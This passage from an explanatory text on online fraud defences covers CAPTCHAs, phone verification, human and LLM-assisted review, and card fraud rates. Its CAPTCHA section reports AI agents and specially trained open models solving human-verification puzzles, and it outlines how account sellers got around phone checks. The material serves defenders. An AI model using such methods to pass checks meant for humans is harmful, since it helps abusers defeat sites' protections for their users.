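A bot can be programmed to acknowledge a warning, but a CAPTCHA is supposed to need a person. Attackers first got around this by having people solve the CAPTCHAs for them. Stein and colleagues describe Koobface, malware that spread on Facebook. When the site challenged an infected account, Koobface copied the CAPTCHA into a window on the victim's screen and warned that the computer would shut down unless they solved it. Many victims did, and Koobface sent their answers to Facebook. It passed CAPTCHAs about as often as ordinary users did.

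Other attackers paid people to solve CAPTCHAs. *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, a 2014 study by Thomas, Iatskiv and other researchers inside and outside Google, examined the black market in Google accounts. Human solvers charged $0.70 per 1,000 CAPTCHAs and got more than 95% right, while software that cost $30 a month got about half right. Google had shown a CAPTCHA during 56% of the abusive registrations in the study, and 96% of the answers were correct.

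At that price, a CAPTCHA adds 0.07 cents to the cost of a fake account. A spammer who earns 30 cents a day from each account recovers this in under four minutes. A scraper that had to solve a CAPTCHA for each of 10 million requests would pay $7,000, but a site could hardly ask its honest visitors to solve one for every page.

AI models can now solve many CAPTCHAs without human help. In *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), which tested agents on 20 types of modern puzzle, people solved 93.3% and every agent did far worse. The best reached only about 40%, according to *CaptchaMind* (2026). Scores on other collections of puzzles have since been higher:

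| Solver | Source | CAPTCHAs solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, a general model from OpenAI | *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, a general model from Google | *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* | 59.9% |
| Open model before special training | *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* | 39.3% |
| The same model after special training | *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* | 84.2% |
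| Model trained to solve CAPTCHAs, on real-world examples | *CaptchaMind* | 71.0% |

The collections differ, so the rise from 40% doesn't measure progress exactly. OpenAI and Google have also released stronger models since these tests. The gain from special training matters most for defenders, because criminals can train an open model too.

An attacker doesn't need to match human accuracy on the first attempt. If a site allows three attempts and a bot has a 56.8% chance of passing each one, about 92% of bots will get through, assuming the attempts are independent. Allowing only one attempt would lock out about one person in fifteen, based on the human score in *Open CaptchaWorld*.

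Sites can respond by judging how a visitor solves the puzzle as well as whether the answer is correct. *HLL* (2026), another test for AI agents, includes a setting in which a correct answer counts only if the agent also passes checks on its behaviour while solving the puzzle. An attacker can then try to make that behaviour look human.

A CAPTCHA that still stops some bots can be worth keeping. In the spam example with a weight of 10, showing one to the medium group is worthwhile only if it stops more than 15% of the spam. Below that, the trouble it causes honest people outweighs the benefit of stopping the spam.

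### Phone verification

Many sites ask new users for a phone number and send a code to it. Phone numbers are harder to get in bulk than CAPTCHA answers, and Thomas and colleagues found that phone-verified accounts cost 10 to 100 times as much as others. They tracked 14 sellers' prices and bought Google accounts from seven of them, for $85 to $500 per 1,000. They also examined 300,000 phone-verified accounts that Google had disabled for abuse.

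The price was a useful test of the defence, because sellers who find a cheaper way in can charge less. During the study, the price of accounts fell by 30% to 40%. The sellers had found this method:

1. They solved one CAPTCHA to get a free internet phone number from a text-message service.
2. They used that number to claim five forwarding numbers from Google Voice, Google's own phone service.
3. They registered five Google accounts with each forwarding number.

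Solving one CAPTCHA therefore yielded 25 accounts, and the phone check had become cheaper to pass than the CAPTCHA it was meant to strengthen. This method accounted for 60% to 80% of the phone-verified accounts that Google disabled between October and January.

In January, Google blocked internet phone numbers that people could get by solving a CAPTCHA. It limited other known internet numbers, and numbers from some Indian and Indonesian carriers, to one account each. Blocking those carriers completely would have shut out many honest people. Among the carriers that abusive accounts used most, only 41% of registrations through Bandwidth.com, which supplied the internet numbers, were legitimate, compared with 91% to 99% for the next seven.

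After the change, the price of accounts returned to its earlier level. Reversing a 30% to 40% fall takes a rise of about 43% to 67% from the lowest point. Thomas and Bursztein (2015), in *New research*, a post on Google's security blog, wrote that Google had made accounts 30% to 40% more expensive. The slides show that Google reversed a fall, which is less impressive than raising the price above its starting level.

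The sellers also adapted. When the researchers bought another 2,478 accounts in April, 12% had used Bandwidth.com numbers, down from 80%. Some sellers had moved to internet phone services that the researchers hadn't seen before and were registering as many accounts per number as Google allowed.

Sharing numbers this way makes phone verification much cheaper than it looks. If a number costs *K* and verifies *m* accounts, and each account has other costs of *c*, an account costs *K*/*m* + *c*. In the 2014 study, SIM cards cost $140 to $420 per 1,000, or at least 14 cents each. A 14-cent card used for five accounts adds less than 3 cents to each, which helps explain how sellers could charge as little as 8.5 cents per account. In *Identity Amortization*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) analysed the published prices and concluded that assuming one number per account overstates an attacker's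 costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. They recommend limiting accounts per phone number, which doesn't affect a person who has only one account.

A single company can't stop sellers from using the same number on other sites. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published in December 2025, reports that one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms. Sellers recover its cost on popular apps, and the rest is profit. The researchers tracked the price of passing one phone check over the year to July 2025:

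| Country | Average price per verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high verification prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. Those rules do little for a site that accepts numbers from any country, because an attacker can use a number from a country where verification is cheaper. WhatsApp and Telegram show users' phone numbers, which makes a foreign number easier to spot. Their verifications cost $1.02 and $0.89 on average, compared with about $0.08 for Facebook.

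Attackers can also avoid paying at all by using disposable phone numbers, which websites offer to anyone who needs to receive a code. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) found that messages sent to these numbers to create fake accounts had grown from thousands a year in 2018 to millions.

Refusing suspicious numbers still gives sites some protection. According to OpenAI's *Can I use a premium number, landline, Google Voice, or other VoIP phone number?*, the company doesn't accept such numbers because fraud is more common with them. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and more than 90% of the time with another. Much of the difference came from whether the seller used virtual numbers or physical SIM cards. If buyers have to pay for failures, a 10-cent verification that works 21% of the time costs about 48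 cents per verified account.

A phone check works much better when the site already has the account owner's number. Thomas and Moscicki (2019), in *New research*, another post on Google's security blog, described a year-long study of attempts to hijack accounts, which covered more than 1.2 million accounts according to the security company Duo. Sending a code to the owner's recovery phone number blocked 100% of automated bots, 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted attacks. Someone opening a fake account can use any number, including one bought in bulk, but a hijacker needs the code sent to the owner's phone. The attackers who got through probably tricked owners into revealing the code or took over their phone numbers.

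## What human reviewers add

A company that can't decide whether to block an item or let it through can also ask a human reviewer. Reviewers do at least five jobs in a fraud defence, and they need to see different cases for each one.

| Job | Cases that suit it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decide hard cases | Those the classifier is unsure about | Stripe's default rules send payments at the elevated risk level to review |
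| Supply training labels | Those whose labels would change the model most | Bank investigators report on the riskiest cards each day |
| Spot new attacks | Recent or unusual items, whatever their score | Microsoft's investigators worked out how a phone-charge fraud operated |
| Measure the system | A random sample | Facebook's experts labelled 20,000 random accounts a day |
| Write rules | Groups of similar cases | Bluesky's analysts write rules against new spam |

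Reviewers have limited time to divide between two kinds of checks. Checking the highest-scoring payments stops the most fraud that day. Checking random payments also reveals fraud that the classifier scores as safe, but very slowly. If 0.1% of payments are fraudulent, someone who checks 200 random payments a day will find about one fraud in a five-day week.

### Eighty malware reviews a day

Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015), in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, measured how much reviewers' labels improve a classifier. They used 1.1 million files submitted to VirusTotal between January 2012 and June 2014. They trained an initial model on the 2012 files, then retrained it every week and tested each version on the following week's files.

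Without reviewers, the model learned only from the antivirus verdicts that existed at the time of training. It detected 72% of the malware at a false positive rate of 0.5%. When the researchers trained it on verdicts from months later, which no company could have had at the time, it detected 91%. Late and missing labels lowered detection by 19 percentage points. Ten reviews a day raised detection to 77%, and 80 a day raised it to 89%, recovering 17 of the 19 points. On average, the first ten daily reviews added half a point each, and the next 70 added about a sixth of a point each.

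The gain depended on which files the reviewers got. Each week, the system sorted the new files like this:

1. If the antivirus programs agreed that a file was malicious, it went into the training data as malware without a review. This is fairly safe, because antivirus programs miss malware much more often than they raise false alarms. Among files that VirusTotal scanned more than once, 29.6% gained five or more detections between the first scan and the last, and 0.25% lost that many.
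2. If no antivirus program flagged a file but the current model gave it a very high score, it also went in as malware.
3. Reviewers got the highest-scoring of the remaining files, up to the daily limit.
4. Everything else went in as legitimate.

Unreviewed files are treated as legitimate in training, so a review changes the training data only when it finds malware. Miller and colleagues therefore sent reviewers the files most likely to be malware. Active learning usually picks the files the model is least certain about, but at a false positive rate of 0.1%, that approach detected 17 percentage points less malware than their full method.

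They also gave ten times the normal weight to files that a reviewer judged legitimate. Otherwise, thousands of automatic labels would have outweighed the few from reviewers, as probably happened when Dal Pozzolo and colleagues pooled investigators' reports with late labels.

The improved model also caught malware that every antivirus program on VirusTotal missed when the files first appeared. There were 6,873 such files, and at a threshold with an overall false positive rate of 0.1%, the model caught 32% of them, or about 2,200. It wrongly flagged about 120 of the 61,213 legitimate files with no detections, so about 95% of its flags on undetected files were right.

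Miller and colleagues simulated the human reviewers by revealing the verdict that antivirus programs eventually reached, mostly in new scans at least eight months after the last file arrived. The 89% detection rate therefore assumes reviewers who never make a mistake. With simulated reviewers who caught 90% of the malware and wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate files, detection fell to 82%, which preserved 10 of the 17 percentage points gained from review.

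Real mistakes probably aren't random like those simulated ones. A file that looks harmless to the model may look harmless to a person too, especially if its developer disguised it well. Reviewers would then repeatedly confirm the same mistake, which does more harm to a model than scattered errors.

The figure of 80 reviews a day also depends on the size of the collection. The study had about 1,200 files a day, so reviewers saw about 7% of them. A large antivirus company received about 300,000 files a day at the time, and reviewing the same share would mean about 20,000 reviews a day. Miller and colleagues answer that a company could train on a random subset, since their own model outperformed the antivirus programs on VirusTotal after training on only about 1% of the site's submissions. But a subset that small would contain few examples of rare malware.

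### Google's experts on bad advertisements

*Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild* (Sculley, Otey and colleagues, 2011) describes a working system, with human experts, that Google used to block ads for such things as counterfeit goods, impossible diets, phishing pages and malware. Blocking an honest advertiser and showing a harmful ad were both very harmful mistakes, so Google couldn't accept more of one to avoid the other.

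The system first used a coarse model to filter out ads that were clearly fine, then more specialised models to look for each type of bad ad. Google blocked or allowed an ad automatically when the models were confident, and could send it to an expert when they weren't. The same model could have a strict threshold for automatic blocking and a looser one for choosing which ads experts should see.

Google first tried cheap crowd workers, but their labels weren't good enough. Reviewers had to know intricate policies and spot clever tricks, so Google trained and paid specialists instead. Using anonymous volunteers was also risky because dishonest advertisers could have joined them and submitted false labels.

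Expert time was now scarce, and Google needed it to settle hard cases, improve the models, notice new trends, check the most widely seen ads, and produce unbiased estimates of precision and recall. Google had been drawing a separate sample for each purpose. It replaced these with one sample of ads grouped by language, status (new, recently blocked, or other active ads) and the models' combined score. Reviews of middle-scoring ads helped most with training, and reviews of high-scoring ads that were still running caught bad advertisers. The sample included a few ads from every group so that experts saw the full range.

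A team can also use such a sample to measure the system's performance, with the same kind of weighting as a holdout. Suppose a million ads have low scores and 10,000 have high scores, and experts review 500 from each group.

| Group | Ads | Reviewed | Bad ads found | Each reviewed ad represents | Estimated bad ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores | 1,000,000 | 500 | 1 | 2,000 ads | 2,000 |
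| High scores | 10,000 | 500 | 400 | 20 ads | 8,000 |

The experts find 401 bad ads and estimate that there are 10,000 in total. If they had reviewed 1,000 ads at random, they would have found about ten. But the estimate for low-scoring ads is uncertain because it is based on a single bad ad.

Within each group, Google favoured ads that many people saw. It divided each ad's number of views by a random number between 0 and 1 and picked the ads with the highest results. Suppose it picks two ads from a group of five:

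| Views | Random number | Result | Picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.5 | 200,000 | Yes |
| 5,000 | 0.8 | 6,250 | No |
| 2,000 | 0.1 | 20,000 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 1,667 | No |
| 500 | 0.9 | 556 | No |

The highest result among the ads that were not selected, 6,250, becomes the minimum weight. The ad with 100,000 views counts as 100,000, and the ad with 2,000 views counts as 6,250 because it also represents the small ads nobody reviewed. Together they give an estimate of 106,250 views, close to the true total of 108,500. This method almost always includes the biggest ads and still gives small ones a chance of being selected.

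Sculley and colleagues report that the combined sample increased the experts' effective impact by 50% and produced unbiased measurements about ten times faster, at no extra cost. They don't explain how they measured impact.

By sampling blocked ads, Google also learned where it was blocking honest advertisers. A payment company needs a holdout to learn this, but an expert can often recognise a bad ad by looking at it, so Google could check its blocks without showing the ads to users.

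When experts noticed a new kind of bad ad, active learning often let them build a model for it from only a few dozen labelled examples. This works only if some examples can be found, so for very rare types, Google gave its experts a search tool to look for ads that matched a hunch.

Experts could also write rules. Sculley and colleagues, who came from machine learning, were surprised that these rules had extremely high precision. Rules accounted for less than 4% of the system's total effect, but experts could use them to respond to a new attack within minutes. The 4% probably understates their value, because it is a share of all the bad ads the system dealt with, and most of those were of familiar types. Google monitored each rule and removed those that had stopped working.

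Google had senior experts re-rate samples of the base-level reviewers' decisions, and an independent group of senior experts double-checked the results. It also asked large numbers of ordinary people for their opinions, which on the whole agreed strongly with the experts'. But Google published no error rates, and Miller and colleagues complained that its paper also leaves out how many reviewers Google needed and how much each additional one contributed.

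### PayPal's early mix of software and analysts

PayPal had combined software with analysts a decade earlier, when fraud threatened to bankrupt it. In a recorded talk, Stanford eCorner's *Coping with Fraud* (2004), co-founder Max Levchin said PayPal was losing about $12 million a month to fraud in June 2000.

Sequoia Capital's *PayPal* explains that a typical thief charged stolen cards through many accounts, moved the money into one account and withdrew it. Each payment might look ordinary, but the pattern of twenty accounts paying into one looks unusual. In a 2002 press release on CPWire, Levchin said that PayPal's software, Igor, made such patterns "transparent to our fraud analysts". A PayPal patent, *System and method for depicting on-line transactions* (Levchin and Frezza, 2007), describes drawing the payments as a network, with accounts as points, payments as lines, and colours or sounds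 marking anything notable. In BCG's *A Conversation with PayPal Cofounder Max Levchin*, Levchin later said the general lesson was to find the best people to recognise patterns and leave the data processing to computers.

Human analysts did not protect PayPal's honest users from errors in its fraud software, Igor. Boing Boing's *Terrific overview of PayPal and* (2001) quotes an article saying that an early version of Igor prompted employees to freeze many honest users' accounts. These users couldn't reach customer service, and many complained to the Better Business Bureau. PayPal then made Igor more selective and staffed a call centre in Omaha with more than 400 people, who answered questions and unfroze accounts. A staff of that size could not have reviewed every payment. PayPal's *S-1*, a prospectus from 2002, reports 295,000 payments a day. If each review took three minutes, 400 people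 could check about 64,000 payments in an eight-hour day.

PayPal's losses fell a long way, but the exact figures are uncertain. The company handled $249 million in the whole second quarter of 2000, so a loss of $12 million in June would be at least 5% of that month's payments. Levchin recalled only that the rate had been well above 1%, and gave both 0.55% and 0.37% for the end of 2001 in the same talk. In a later interview with Sequoia Capital, Levchin said the rate was about 0.19% on leaving the company in 2002. The company's accounts are better evidence because they date from the time. PayPal set aside $3.1 million for transaction losses in the first quarter of 2001 and $6.9 million a year later, which were about 0.48% and 0.47% of the payment volumes in the prospectus.

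PayPal kept its loss rate steady while its payments more than doubled. We don't know how much its analysts contributed, because PayPal had also introduced CAPTCHAs and a way to verify bank accounts.

### How often experts are wrong

Aonzo, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification*, tested how well people judge suspicious files. They recruited 38 malware experts, mostly from security companies, and 72 students. Each person had an hour to classify 20 Windows programs, 11 of them malicious, from sandbox reports. The reports started blank, and participants lost points for each section they opened, such as network activity or file changes.

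Experts got 16.1 of the 20 files right on average, and students got 13.7. Nobody got all 20 right. Among the experts, accuracy was not significantly related to years of experience, and the five with more than ten years made two or three mistakes each.

Experts made more mistakes on legitimate programs than on malicious ones, misclassifying an average of 2.3 out of 9 (26%) compared with 1.7 out of 11 (15%). Miller and colleagues had assumed that reviewers would wrongly flag only 5% of legitimate files. But the two studies aren't directly comparable, because the game penalised thorough checking and included some deliberately confusing files. The researchers wrote one of these files themselves. It was a harmless keyboard-shortcut tool that intercepts keystrokes just as password-stealing software does.

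Second opinions would have helped little in the game. Most experts misjudged the same three files, so a majority vote of all 38 would have scored 17 out of 20, barely better than one average expert. If reviewers made independent mistakes, the majority verdict of three who are each right 80% of the time would be right about 90% of the time.

People's and models' mistakes overlapped less. Two machine-learning models, trained on about 22,000 other files, got 16 and 17 right. The keyboard tool was the only file that both the better model and the experts' majority got wrong. They disagreed on four files and were both right about the other 15. A company could have a person and a model judge each file separately, then investigate the disagreements.

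The models relied more on the file's contents, while people preferred to look at what the program did when it ran. Both models missed a program that contacted a malicious website. Every expert who identified it had looked at its network activity. They may also have looked up the address, which the models couldn't do.

Reviewers were also often overconfident. At the end of the game, Aonzo and colleagues asked each player how many files they had been unsure about. About half of the experts had made more mistakes than the number they gave. A company that escalates only the cases its reviewers feel unsure about would therefore miss many of their errors.

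### Which cases are worth reviewing

No company can manually review everything it receives. *A Close Look at a Daily Dataset of Malware Samples* (Ugarte-Pedrero, Graziano and Balzarotti, 2018) reports that a security company can receive more than a million new files a day. At 30 seconds per file, reviewing a million files would take more than 1,000 analysts a full day. In practice, hardly any of the files reach an expert. The paper cites earlier research which found that most files from highly targeted attacks had been in security companies' collections for months or years before anyone discovered the attack.

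Reviewer error also limits which cases are worth reviewing. Suppose a payment has a probability *y* of being fraudulent. Passing a fraud costs *L*, and blocking an honest customer costs *H*. Without a review, the company chooses the cheaper decision, with an expected cost equal to the smaller of

*yL* (pass) and (1 − *y*)*H* (block)

If a review costs *c*, and reviewers miss a share *m* of frauds and wrongly block a share *a* of honest payments, the expected cost with a review is

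*c* + *ymL* + (1 − *y*)*aH*

The table uses invented costs (*L* = $100, *H* = $20 and *c* = $1) and the experts' error rates from the game (15% and 26%).

| Probability of fraud | Best decision without review | Cost without review | Cost with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Pass | $2.00 | $6.40 |
| 10% | Pass | $10.00 | $7.18 |
| 20% | Block | $16.00 | $8.16 |
| 60% | Block | $8.00 | $12.08 |

Reviewing is worthwhile here when the probability of fraud is between about 7% and 46%. If reviewers never made mistakes, the range would be 1% to 95%. When a payment is almost certainly honest, a fallible reviewer makes matters worse, because the harm from wrongly blocking good customers outweighs the benefit of catching frauds. This is another reason for Google's tiers, besides the shortage of experts.

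The formula counts only the decision on that one payment, but a review also produces a label, which can improve thousands of later decisions. It can therefore make sense to review some cases outside the range to get labels for training and measurement. Reviewers don't need the power to block anything in those cases.

### Review with a language model

Language models can now do part of the reviewer's work. Trident's model, for instance, reads the same kind of sandbox report as the players in the malware game. The Chinese online retailer JD.com has gone further by using a model in its daily review process. *SHERLOCK* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which writes an analysis of each suspicious case and recommends a verdict for a human expert to accept or correct.

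General models did badly at this without help because they lacked knowledge of the business. One classified 20 delivery orders from the same restaurant as bot activity because they all came from the same IP address. JD.com's experts knew that people on a university campus or in an office building often share an IP address. On 1,000 test cases, general models wrongly flagged at least 58% of the legitimate ones. The best known of these models, DeepSeek-R1, dates from January 2025. Current models would probably do better, but someone would still have to supply a company's internal terms and customs.

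JD.com therefore built a knowledge base of 1,850 entries, which its experts checked. It contains definitions of terms, past cases, combinations of warning signs, and innocent explanations for odd behaviour. Sherlock works on a case as follows:

1. It looks up unfamiliar terms and similar past cases.
2. It lists possible signs of fraud.
3. It checks this list against the facts of the case, then searches the knowledge base for signs it missed and for innocent explanations.

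The underlying model is small, and JD.com trained it on cases that experts had corrected.

In a randomised test, 80% of cases went through Sherlock. The rest went through the older system, a mixture of rules and conventional models that gave reviewers a standard text listing the most important features.

| Measure | Older system | Sherlock |
|---|---|---|
| Average review time | 15.24 minutes | 3.13 minutes |
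| Review time exceeded by the slowest 5% of cases | 45.10 minutes | 8.50 minutes |
| Analyses that experts accepted | 31% | 82% |
| Cases a day | 945 | 4,600 |

The rise in cases a day only reflects the shorter review time, since both daily counts work out to about 240 hours of review.

Sherlock saves enough time to change which cases are worth reviewing. If a reviewer costs $40 an hour, a review costs about $10 with the older system and $2 with Sherlock. With the other numbers from the earlier example, a review can save at most $9.83, so a $10 review is never worthwhile. A $2 review is worthwhile when the probability of fraud is between about 8% and 43%.

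That calculation assumes that faster reviews are equally accurate, which Lu and colleagues didn't measure. They report how often experts accepted an analysis, but not how often the final decisions were right or how much fraud the company prevented. Acceptance is a poor substitute for accuracy, as the results on the 1,000 test cases show. The older system wrongly flagged 4% of legitimate cases, compared with 10% for Sherlock, and caught nearly as much fraud (82% against 84%). These figures imply that it was right about 89% of the time and Sherlock about 87%. Yet experts accepted only 31% of the older system's analyses, so they must have been judging the explanation as much as the verdict.

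Reviewers could therefore accept a wrong verdict if its explanation is persuasive. The malware game shows how this might happen. Aonzo and colleagues included a harmless disk-usage program that five antivirus programs had wrongly flagged. Among players who looked at the antivirus results, 23 of 28 experts still judged it correctly, but only 20 of 61 students did. When the antivirus results were right, more than 90% of both groups were right too. Experienced reviewers may catch a machine's mistakes, but a company that relies on AI so it can hire cheaper, less experienced reviewers would lose some of that protection.

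JD.com also uses acceptance to decide when to retrain. It retrains the model when the seven-day average falls 5% below the stable level that followed the last update. If acceptance settled at 86% after one update, for example, the next would start when the average fell to about 82%. Over 90 days, Lu and colleagues saw acceptance fall and recover twice. They attribute the falls to changes in fraudsters' tactics. Acceptance took about a week to recover after the first retraining and settled at 86%, then reached 87% after the second. Until the model is retrained, staff can add a description of a new tactic to the knowledge base, and the description takes effect at once, much like a written rule.

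Retraining the model when reviewers accept fewer of its suggestions is much faster than waiting weeks for chargebacks, but it depends on the reviewers staying alert. If they grow tired and approve whatever the model suggests, acceptance rises and retraining never starts. It also won't start if a new tactic fools both the model and the reviewers, or if the fraud never reaches review. A company could test whether its reviewers are alert by mixing in cases with known answers, some with a deliberately wrong analysis, and counting how many of the wrong ones they correct. Random checks of cases the system never sent for review would help with the other two problems.

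## Payment fraud losses since the 1990s

The studies so far each measured one part of a defence, usually over weeks or months. Payments allow a broader check because card companies and central banks have long recorded both fraud losses and customer spending. Losses divided by spending give a fraud rate, expressed in basis points. Many factors affect this rate, including classifiers, rules, reviewers, chips in cards, laws and how hard criminals try, so it is a good measure of the outcome but weak evidence about the cause.

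### Neural networks at the card issuers

Card fraud was growing quickly when neural networks were introduced to detect it. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported an estimate that US losses on four major cards had risen from $125 million in 1983 to $720 million in 1992. Many banks relied on crude rules. Mellon Bank, for example, flagged any account with more than four transactions in a day, whatever the customer's habits, according to American Banker's *Neural network proves potent ally in war against credit card fraud*.

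HNC launched Falcon in 1992. It rated each account with two models, one trained on fraud from all of HNC's client banks and one based on the cardholder's own spending. A bank could therefore learn from fraud at other banks, and a purchase that was normal for one customer could look suspicious for another. In 1993 Falcon covered about 25 million accounts, and by 2001 HNC's products helped screen 85% of US credit card transactions, according to CU Times' *Major Vendor Now Bids to Throw Neural Net Over Money Launderers* (2001).

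Colonial National Bank said Falcon cut its losses from counterfeit cards and cards stolen in the post by as much as 50%. Mellon, which bought a rival neural network from Nestor, gave more detail.

| Mellon Bank | Old rules | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged each day | Up to 1,000 transactions | About 400 accounts |
| Calls to cardholders each day | About 150 | About 120 |
| Frauds found | 1 a week | 4 a day |
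| Wait between flagging and investigation | 11 days | 2 days |

If Mellon's staff worked seven days a week, they found about one fraud per 1,050 calls before the new system was installed and one per 30 afterwards. Most calls still went to honest customers. Seven months after installation, Mellon forecast that its 1993 losses would fall by 40%.

Losses fell across the industry too. American Banker's *Visa, MasterCard Fraud Losses Down for 2d Year in Row* reports that in 1994 Visa's worldwide fraud rate fell by 20.9%, to 10.2 basis points, and Mastercard's by 11.4%, to 12.5. Before the declines began, Visa's losses had grown for ten years and Mastercard's for six. Both companies credited neural networks and new security features on the cards.

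Security features seem to have caused much of the decline. Fraud on cards that never reached their owners fell the most, by 28% at Visa and 20% at Mastercard. American Express had already cut this kind of fraud by 70% by 1993 with a sticker that told customers to phone and activate the card, according to American Banker's *This old school method for foiling card fraud*. Counterfeit losses fell by 6.1% at Visa but rose by 24.3% at Mastercard, which blamed the rise on Visa's quicker adoption of a secret code in the magnetic stripe. Many banks issued both brands and could score both with the same software, so the code is a likelier explanation for the gap than the models.

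### The rate over three decades

No single series runs from 1992 to the present. FICO, which now sells Falcon, reports in its *Infographic* that US credit card losses fell from 18 basis points in 1992 to 5.2 in 2012, and acknowledges that many factors contributed. In *Payment card fraud*, a guest post on FICO's website, Littas recalls European losses of 15 basis points a quarter of a century before the post. BIIA's *The Chip and Sophisticated Fraud Prediction Systems Reducing Payment Card Fraud* reports that European losses later fell to four basis points or less, and credits chip cards and prediction software.

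A vendor has an interest in such figures, but the trade publication Nilson Report also found a decline. It reported that the worldwide fraud rate fell for about a decade and reached 4.46 basis points in 2010, according to PYMNTS's *U.S. Leads the World in Credit Card Fraud, states The Nilson Report*.

The levels are harder to compare. PYMNTS's *Credit, Debit Card Fraud Losses Reached $21.84 Billion Last Year* reports Nilson's US rate for 2015 as 11.76 basis points. That is more than double FICO's figure for 2012. Nilson adds together the losses of card issuers, merchants and payment processors, whereas FICO doesn't specify in its post whose losses it counts.

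Four series cover the years since 2010:

- **Worldwide.** Nilson surveys more than 2,000 companies and covers credit, debit and prepaid cards. Its latest figure is in Nilson Report's *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026), and Payments Dive gives its 2016 peak.
- **US debit cards.** The Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs*, published in December 2025, covers cards from banks with more than $10 billion in assets.
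- **Europe.** The European Central Bank's *Report on card fraud in 2020 and 2021* covers 2016 to 2021. The two later figures come from a joint report with the European Banking Authority, quoted in nocash.ro's *Payment fraud reported by the industry across the EEA* (2024), and may not be strictly comparable.
- **UK.** UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the British banks' trade body, covers cards issued in the UK.

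| Year | Worldwide | US debit | Europe | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 4.5 | – | – | – |
| 2011 | – | 7.8 | – | – |
| 2016 | 7.2 | – | 4.1 | 8.4 |
| 2020 | 6.8 | – | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| 2021 | 6.6 | 17.5 | 2.8 | 6.3 |
| 2022 | 6.8 | – | 2.6 (first half) | 6.0 |
| 2023 | 6.6 | 17.6 | 3.1 (first half) | 5.8 |
| 2024 | 6.4 | – | – | 6.0 |
| 2025 | – | – | – | 5.7 |

All rates are in basis points. The worldwide rate rose by about 60% between 2010 and 2016, then fell by about 10%. The US debit rate more than doubled. The UK rate fell by about a third, but some of its early values are probably listed under the wrong year. Combined with the losses in the same report, the UK rates for 2017 to 2019 would mean that card spending rose by 41% in 2018 and fell by 23% in 2019, which is not believable. The long-term fall still holds, because the rates for 2016 and 2017 are both above 8.

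In Australia, by contrast, the rate rose from 5.8 basis points in 2020 (AusPayNet, *Fraud Statistics Jan 20*) to 7.9 in 2024 (AusPayNet, *Fraud Statistics Jan*). About half of the 2024 losses came from online purchases overseas, where fraud accounted for more than 1% of the money spent.

### Chips, PINs and signatures

The magnetic stripe on a card holds the same data at every payment, so a criminal who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip protects against this without a classifier. It calculates a new code for each payment from a secret that stays inside the chip, so copied data are useless at a chip reader.

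UK Finance credits chips for the steady fall in card counterfeiting since 2008. Counterfeit losses on UK cards fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025, and criminals now use counterfeit cards mainly in countries that still lack chip readers.

The United States moved to chip cards in 2015. The card networks encouraged the change with a liability shift, which made whichever side had not adopted chips, the bank or the shop, pay for counterfeit fraud. *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* (Hayashi, 2026) compared debit networks that traditionally relied on signatures (dual-message networks, such as Visa and Mastercard) with those that traditionally relied on PINs (single-message networks, such as Star and Pulse).

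| In-person payments, 2023 | Fraud rate (basis points) |
|---|---|
| US debit, dual-message networks | 14.2 |
| US debit, single-message networks | 5.1 |
| Australia, credit and debit | 1.0 |
| European Economic Area, credit and debit | 0.7 |

Banks in all these places score payments with models, and FICO says that Falcon alone monitors two thirds of the world's credit card transactions. Differences between models are therefore unlikely to explain the twentyfold gap between the first row and the last. The way cardholders prove their identity is a more likely explanation. The comparison between the two US networks is rougher because they also carry different mixes of purchases.

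Chip cards reduced counterfeit fraud less in the United States than in Britain. The Kansas City Fed (2025) found that the counterfeit fraud rate on single-message networks rose from 3.2 basis points in 2015 to 4.4 in 2017, then fell to 1.7 in 2021. On dual-message networks, the rate didn't decline between 2015 and 2021, and it was still 8.0 basis points in 2023.

### Authentication rules in Europe

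European law requires strong customer authentication for many online payments, which means customers have to prove their identity in two different ways, for example with a password and a code sent to their phone. Most countries began to enforce this for online card payments around the start of 2021.

The European card fraud rate stayed between 3.5 and 3.7 basis points from 2017 to 2020, then fell to 2.8 in 2021. The European Central Bank linked the fall to the new rules because online fraud declined strongly at merchants whose payments went through Europe's own system. The Paypers' *EBA and ECB report flags stable fraud rates but rising losses* reports much higher fraud rates for payments without the extra check, especially those to recipients outside the European Economic Area. Overseas payments may be riskier for other reasons too, but a fall of more than a fifth in one year, after four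 years of little change, is strong evidence that the rules worked.

Classifiers still matter under these rules because a payment company may skip the extra check when its own analysis rates a payment as low-risk, provided its fraud rate stays below a set limit. A company with a better classifier can therefore skip the check on more payments, which benefits its customers but doesn't change the loss rate.

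Criminals have since found ways around the check. UK Finance reports that they trick customers into revealing their one-time codes, then use them to add the card to a digital wallet or make a purchase. Losses on European cards rose by 29% in 2024, to €1.3 billion, according to FStech's *Payment fraud rate in EEA remained stable in 2024*. Card spending is unlikely to have grown that fast, so the card fraud rate probably rose again.

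That report's headline fraud rate, stable at about 0.002%, covers all payments, including large transfers between companies, so it is a poor guide to the risk of fraud on a card.

### Who pays for the fraud

The Federal Reserve also reports how the parties to a payment share the losses. Multiplying each party's share by the overall rate shows who bore the rise in US debit fraud.

| Losses borne by | 2011 | 2023 |
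|---|---|---|
| Card issuers | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Merchants | 3.0 | 8.8 |
| Cardholders | 0.1 | 3.8 |
| Total (basis points) | 7.8 | 17.6 |

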